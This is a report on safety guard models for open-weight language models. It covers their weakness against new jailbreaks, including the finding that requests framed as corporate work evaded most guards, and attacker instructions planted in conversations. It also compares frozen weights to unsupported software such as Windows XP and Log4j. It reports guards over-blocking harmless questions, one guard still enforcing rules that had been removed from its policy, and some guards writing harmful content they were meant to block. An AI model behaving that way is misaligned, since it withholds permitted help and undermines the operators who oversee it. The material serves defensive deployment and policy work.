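The guard handled exceptions much better when it checked one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged for it. A policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks instead of one. Writing short policies with few exceptions is a precaution that takes less computation. The bank also doesn't need a perfect list of broken rules, since a guard that finds five out of six can still block the exchange.

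A guard's verdicts may also fail to reflect an edit to its policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by removing from a policy only the rules that an unsafe conversation had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard, a policy-reading guard with 8 billion weights, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's verdicts apparently depended partly on a built-in standard of harm. A deployer who loosens a rule should check that the guard has stopped enforcing the old version.

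The content that the guard reads can also contain instructions from the attacker. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes guards that receive the policy as trusted instructions and the conversation in a separate section marked as untrusted. This separation helps only if the guard follows the policy and ignores instructions in the conversation. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user's message could make the model output a phrase that its system message prohibited. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model avoided the phrase 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The models were acting as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they work as guards, but a bank should include such attempts in its own tests.

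### How well guards cope with new attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the most useful independent comparison. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The table leaves out a community version of the original Llama Guard.

| Guard | Harmless prompts judged correctly | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
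|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

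Every guard did worse overall on the new prompts, but the two sets aren't equally difficult. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, which most guards judge correctly, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in each set, and was no worse at catching the new ones.

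Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The guards may also have learned to recognise blunt wording. Most of the new prompts present a request as business or research, and guards misjudged 96.8% of those framed as corporate work.

Some of these misjudgements are debatable. One of the new prompts asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up access), which a bank might well want its assistant to answer. The low scores partly reflect disagreement about what a guard should block, so a deployer would learn more by testing guards on prompts from its own service.

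Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the most accurate guards on new prompts, also failed to classify about a third of harmless prompts correctly. If a bank received 10,000 harmless questions a day, either guard would misjudge more than 3,000 of them, compared with about 880 for Qwen3Guard and 270 for Llama Guard 3 8B.

Some of those failures happened because the guard didn't return a usable verdict. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of cases, and Nemotron Safety Guard did so in 13.6%. In some of these answers, the guard wrote the harmful material it should have blocked. The bank's software should never show customers the guard's text, and it needs a rule for cases where it gets no valid verdict. Blocking the exchange is safer, but it also blocks harmless exchanges when the guard malfunctions.

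Young tested only English. Ming and colleagues tested guards on requests rewritten in classical Chinese and measured F1 scores of 93.4 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 59.5 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 40.0 for ShieldGemma 9B. OpenAI's language tests of gpt-oss-safeguard cover general knowledge in chat, not how well it classifies content. The larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, and a guard that understands less of a language will probably judge content in that language less reliably.

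### A bank learns of a new jailbreak

Suppose the bank uses gpt-oss-safeguard, and on a Tuesday morning a fraud investigator at the bank traces a convincing fake message to the bank's own assistant. The times are illustrative, except those from Sangfor's experience.

The investigator tells a security engineer, who spends two hours finding the conversation in the logs, reproducing the jailbreak and searching for other accounts using it. The engineer also suspends those accounts.

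The investigator and the engineer then spend an hour writing a new rule. It prohibits helping to write fake bank messages, whatever reason the user gives. It also includes examples of requests to allow, because many customers ask whether a message they have received is fake.

A colleague who didn't write the rule tests it on 50 variants of the jailbreak and 2,000 harmless questions from earlier conversations. The harmless questions take 100 minutes at three seconds each. If the guard catches the variants and blocks few more harmless questions than before, a manager can approve the change that afternoon.

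If reworded versions still get through, the bank needs to fine-tune a guard. Sangfor's automated system takes about five hours to write examples, three to check them and six to train the guard on eight H100 chips, in addition to the security team's two hours. Most banks don't have such a system, so Sangfor's earlier manual process is probably a better guide to how long the work would take them.

| Way to update | Who prepares it | Who tests it | Time |
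|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy | Fraud investigator and engineer | A colleague | One working day in this example |
| Fine-tune with an automated system | Security team and software | Software, then the bank | 16 to 24 hours, plus release review |
| Fine-tune by hand | Security staff, annotators and engineers | The same team | 40 to 90 hours |
| Install a new release | The guard's publisher | The publisher, then the bank | Possibly months |

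A hospital could follow the same steps, but a pharmacist or doctor would need to choose the harmless test questions. A nurse checking the lethal dose of a painkiller may use the same words as someone planning a poisoning.

A small business may have nobody to do any of this. It can install a guard in an afternoon, but the guard is also a frozen download. If nobody updates it, a jailbreak that gets past it today will still work next year.

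### People who leave the guard out

A guard helps only if the deployer chooses to run it. The bank has a reason to, since its customers send the prompts and the bank suffers if the assistant helps a fraudster. Someone who downloads the same model to write fraudulent messages can leave the guard out. Better guards reduce the harm done through products like the bank's assistant, but they don't prevent deliberate misuse of a private copy.

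Programs that run models locally could install a small guard alongside every model and turn it on by default. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to run that guard in two such programs, Ollama and LM Studio. Many people never change default settings, so a default guard would probably stop some casual misuse and protect children who use a family computer.

A determined user would still switch the guard off, and a hobbyist short of memory might too, to make room for a larger model. The guard would also need updates. Xu and colleagues found that few of the Ollama installations they could see had upgraded after security fixes, so many bundled guards would probably go out of date too unless they updated automatically.

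Hosting companies can run the guard instead and update it for every customer at once. Meta, for example, offers Llama Guard 4 through its own moderation service. But a hospital that chose a local model for privacy would then have to send its conversations to another company. OpenAI doesn't offer gpt-oss-safeguard through its API and describes it as a model to run on infrastructure the deployer controls.

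A hosted guard can also become unavailable. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety* tells users of the free hosted version of the guard released in March 2026 to switch to another model to avoid interruptions. Anyone who had downloaded that guard could keep using it.

Deployers could also share what they learn, much as antivirus companies distribute descriptions of new viruses. If one bank found a jailbreak, others could block it the next day. The closest existing example involves sharing policies rather than attacks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent role-play. OpenAI published them through a community run by ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, and invited others to improve, translate and add to them.

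A feed of actual jailbreaks would be harder to run safely. Attackers could subscribe and try each new technique on every model that has no guard or an outdated one. The operators could limit membership to vetted organisations, but that would exclude many of the small businesses that most need help. They could instead send out updates to a particular guard's weights, which don't spell out the attack, but every deployer would then need the same version of that guard. The operators would also have to check contributions for the kind of poisoning Huang and colleagues demonstrated, since one bad update would reach every subscriber.

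## What unsupported software shows about frozen weights

An open guard that nobody updates goes out of date, and so does the model it protects. For decades, people have run ordinary software that no longer gets updates, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect from frozen weights.

*Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or patches it. Many open models have never had this kind of support. Their publishers may release better versions later, but a licence such as Apache 2.0 provides the files as they are, with no promise of fixes.

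### Windows XP and WannaCry

Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014. On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. WannaCry exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so it could often spread from one machine to the next by itself.

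Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows in March. It had also supplied an XP patch to customers who paid for extra support, but most XP users got it only after the attack.

The available counts suggest that WannaCry mainly affected Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although many news stories blamed XP. Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* reports that Windows 7 accounted for 98.4% of the attacks that the security company Kaspersky detected. Kaspersky counted only attempts that its own software logged and blocked, so its sample leaves out computers without that software. Ars Technica cites a lower estimate, 67% of infections, from the security ratings firm BitSight.

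These figures show that most victims could have had a patch and hadn't installed it, but they don't show that XP was safe to use. The worm didn't work reliably on XP, and a better-written one might have. Windows 7 was also far more common. In the English health service, more than 90% of devices ran Windows 7 and about 5% ran XP, so equal infection rates would still have produced at least 18 infected Windows 7 devices for every infected XP one.

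NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent alerts about the patch on March 17, eight weeks before the WannaCry attack, and again on April 28. It had no formal way to find out whether hospitals had acted on them. Before the attack, it had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. None had passed, but NHS Digital couldn't order them to fix anything. The attack locked 34 trusts out of devices and disrupted at least 46 others. NHS England estimates that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

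Patching was much faster after the attack. NHS England worked with IT suppliers over the weekend to patch family doctors' computers, and by Sunday evening 44% of practices had the necessary patches.

Some MRI scanners in the health service had XP built in, and hospitals couldn't update it themselves. They depended on the scanners' suppliers, whose support was often poor. The National Audit Office says hospitals could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to move results by hand. It also says that properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had installed the patch.

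If hospitals neglected a patch that protected them, people who run models at home will probably neglect corrected weights, which mainly protect others.

### How long old versions last

Flawed software can remain in use long after a fix is available. In August 2018, about 17 months after Microsoft's patch, a WannaCry variant spread to 10,000 machines at the chipmaker TSMC and forced the company to temporarily shut down several factories, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*.

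Log4Shell, the flaw used earlier as a scoring example, has also persisted, even though the software never lost support. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a free fix in December 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, concluded the following July that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. Programmers had often built Log4j into other programs several layers deep, so many organisations didn't know they had it. An open model can go unnoticed inside a product in the same way, especially after someone has fine-tuned and renamed it.

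The end of support for Windows 10, on October 14, 2025, shows how much pressure a publisher can apply and the limits of that pressure. CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) gives usage figures from StatCounter, which analyses visits to websites, and from the games service Steam. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* gives an intermediate StatCounter figure. TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026) and *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) both report an estimate from Lansweeper, an asset management company.

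| Who counted | Date | Windows 10's share |
|---|---|---|
| StatCounter | September 2025 | 43.78% |
| StatCounter | February 2026 | 26.27% |
| StatCounter | September 2026 | 27.77% |
| Lansweeper | July 2026 | 16.9% |
| Steam | September 2026 | 23.61% |

According to StatCounter, Windows 10 lost more than a third of its share around the deadline and then stopped falling. The pattern varies by country. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reports that Windows 10 hit a record low in September, with the biggest shift in Germany, while CNews puts its share in Russia at 54%.

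Some PC owners can't switch to Windows 11 because it doesn't support their processors. People whose graphics cards have little memory have a similar reason to keep an old model if its replacement needs more.

Many of the remaining Windows 10 computers still get security patches. Home users can enrol in the update programme for free if they sync their settings, or for 1,000 reward points or $30. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* reports that Microsoft extended the programme from October 2026 to October 12, 2027 by editing a support page, without an announcement. Companies can buy updates for up to three years after regular support ended, according to heise online's *Windows 10*. The price of these updates rises every year, which Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, gives as the main reason for recent moves to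 Windows 11.

Microsoft can charge customers more each year for staying on an old version because they still need something from it every month. Someone with a complete copy of a model's weights needs nothing more from the publisher, so the publisher can't do the same.

StatCounter's and Lansweeper's counts differ by more than ten percentage points even for one of the world's most widely used programs, largely because they cover different groups of computers. Websites can usually detect which version of Windows a visiting computer runs, but a local model sends out no such information, so its copies are much harder to count.

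### What attackers keep learning

Researchers and attackers continue to find flaws in software after its maker stops fixing it. Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device has about three times as many active known vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 device. The number of newly discovered flaws has also grown. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) counts 1,093 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in Windows and its other products in November 2026, the third month in a row with roughly a thousand. The article links the high numbers to Microsoft's use of AI to find flaws. When an old version shares code with a new one, attackers can also use a patch for the new version to work out where to look in the old one.

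Knowledge about how to attack a frozen model accumulates in the same way, since every technique published for a newer model is also worth trying on older ones. But later jailbreaks add less than later software flaws do, because separate flaws in Windows may give an attacker access to different parts of a computer, while a second universal jailbreak mostly obtains answers the first already did.

### Boot code that nobody can replace

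Phones and games consoles offer a closer parallel. When such a device starts, it first runs a small program stored in read-only memory inside the chip. Manufacturers make this program unchangeable so that an attacker can't replace it, but this also prevents them from correcting its mistakes. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot code, and in 2019 a researcher published one that affected every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Nintendo and Apple could avoid these flaws in newer hardware but couldn't remove them from the devices they had already sold.

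Many owners were pleased, because a flaw of this kind can let them install software that the manufacturer doesn't allow, keep using a device after official updates end, or run pirated games. Some buyers looked up serial numbers to find older consoles that still had the flaw. Windows users don't look for copies vulnerable to WannaCry, but someone who wants unrestricted answers may well look for an old model that is easy to jailbreak.

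Manufacturers still have some influence over flawed devices. Nintendo can ban a modified console from its online services. Apple can add protections in later software, because an iPhone's boot code is only the first of several layers. The publisher of a local model has no similar influence over it.

Flawed devices also become rarer as they break and people throw them away. Weights don't wear out, and anyone with the file can make another perfect copy. But the holder of a model can retrain or replace its weights, which the owner of a phone can't do with boot code.

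### Who the patch protects

A patch for ordinary software usually protects the person who installs it. Even when a flaw mainly harms strangers, as it may when a hijacked home computer sends them spam, few owners want their computers to stay vulnerable, whereas a person who misuses a model wants to keep its flaw.

This changes how much a partial rollout achieves. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers and patches 950. A worm that depends on the flaw can then infect at most 50. Now suppose 1,000 people have a model and 950 install a version that resists a jailbreak. If the other 50 include everyone who wants to misuse the model, the update has prevented no deliberate misuse of those copies. Campaigns to raise the update rate work well against worms but do much less against misuse of private copies.

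Patching software is also more reliable than retraining a model. A programmer can often find the exact lines that cause a flaw and change them, after which the attack fails every time on a patched machine. This can take several tries, as it did with Log4Shell. The first fix was incomplete, and Log4j's developers released further corrections within days, but they could examine the code to work out why each fix had failed. A developer who retrains a model can only measure how often it resists a sample of attacks, as with the "over 99%" that Anthropic reported for its June classifier. Someone who installs corrected weights may therefore still have a vulnerable model.

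Age also affects the danger from unsupported software and frozen weights differently. An attacker usually breaks into an old computer to reach something stored on it or connected to it. A hospital scanner that runs XP is as useful a target in its tenth year as in its first, because it still holds patients' images and connects to the hospital network. Misusers value a model on their own laptop only for its answers, and they will often prefer a newer downloadable model that gives better ones.

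However, publishers could reverse that preference by making newer models safer. If they remove dangerous biology from the training data of every new release, an old model that learned it may become the best one available for dangerous biology. An old model can also become part of a valuable system, as XP did. If a company connects one to its customer records, an outsider who jailbreaks it may be able to reach those records. That company is a potential victim, like the hospitals in 2017, and has the same reasons to patch, isolate or replace what it runs.

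### Promising support for a fixed period

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in their digital products throughout a stated support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see when the period ends. Manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where they are suitable, though users can opt out. Most of these duties apply from December 2027.

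Automatic updates would have helped many of WannaCry's victims. They would also suit safeguards bundled with the program that runs a model's weights, though people who want to misuse the model would opt out.

The Act probably covers a commercial app or device that contains a model, but it is much less clear whether it covers a weights file on its own. Its definitions don't mention model weights, and they describe software as computer code, whereas a weights file is mainly numbers that other code uses. Even if weights count as software, some publishers could be exempt because the Act excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the Act when it obtains harmful text but doesn't compromise anyone's computer. Courts or regulators would have to settle these points.

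Even without a legal duty, a publisher could promise to accept reports about a model for, say, two years and to release corrected weights or an updated guard when someone finds a serious jailbreak. A bank choosing between two open models would have good reason to prefer the one with that promise. A university group or a hobbyist might struggle to afford this support, so the promise makes most sense for large companies that publish capable models.

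### Announcing the end of support

A deployer also needs to know when a publisher has stopped maintaining a model. OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025) announces plans for OpenEoX, a standard machine-readable format for end-of-life notices that would cover commercial and open-source products. OWASP's *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (2026) lists milestones for the format, including the first release, the last date of sale and the end of security support. A post by one of the project's leaders on Cisco's community site applies the idea to AI models.

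Hosting services already publish dates like these. When the cloud company DigitalOcean retires a model, any request to it returns an error, according to the company's *Model Support Policy*. UT Dallas lists end-of-life dates for the models it offers its staff and students, including an NVIDIA-modified version of Llama that it retired on September 18, 2026. In both cases, "end of life" means one service has stopped running the model. NVIDIA has published the weights of the retired Llama model, so people can still use it elsewhere.

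A notice can warn people who run downloaded copies of a model, but it can't fix those copies. A program such as Ollama could check a public list and warn its user that a model has a known jailbreak and is no longer supported. This would be cheap and would reach small businesses that don't follow security news. It would also show people who want to misuse models which ones are vulnerable, but they can already learn that from forums.

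### Listing and replacing old models

In February 2026, CISA went beyond warnings and issued a directive, BOD 26-02, requiring federal civilian agencies to replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers and firewalls. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to find the devices on CISA's list. They have a year to replace those that had already lost support and 18 months to remove all the unsupported devices they identified. Within two years, they must have a continuous process for spotting equipment that is about to lose support. CISA doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and the White House budget office track their progress.

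The directive addresses the problem in the health service, where NHS Digital could send alerts but couldn't check or enforce compliance. It also covers agencies' contracts for managed equipment and hosted services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape*. CISA can act faster in an emergency, as it did in *ED 25-03*, when it told agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco security devices during an attack campaign.

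BOD 26-02 covers equipment that directs network traffic or gives privileged access to a network. A language model does neither, so the directive does not cover model weights. If a firewall contained a small model, an agency would have to replace the firewall when its support ended, but the directive would not apply to the same weights on an office server.

A newer CISA directive on prioritising security updates covers more of an agency's technology. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, it applies to agency assets in any federal information system, including systems that others operate for an agency. It would therefore seem to cover a server running an open model, including security updates for the software that loads the model. But a rule about installing updates has little effect on the weights if their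 publisher never issues updates for them.

Governments could write a similar rule for models, requiring each agency to list every open model it runs, including fine-tuned copies and models inside purchased products, and to record who is responsible for each. The agency would then have to replace any model that had lost support, or put a maintained guard in front of it and disconnect it from sensitive systems. Banks and hospitals could adopt the same practice voluntarily or under their own regulators. The hardest part would be finding models that suppliers had renamed or built into other software, which was also the difficulty with Log4j.

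Such a rule works on organisations that a regulator can inspect. To apply it to private copies, a government would have to ban possession of particular weights and search people's computers for them. Scientists who keep an old model to repeat an experiment would have to delete it, while someone who wanted to misuse the model could hide a copy on a memory card.
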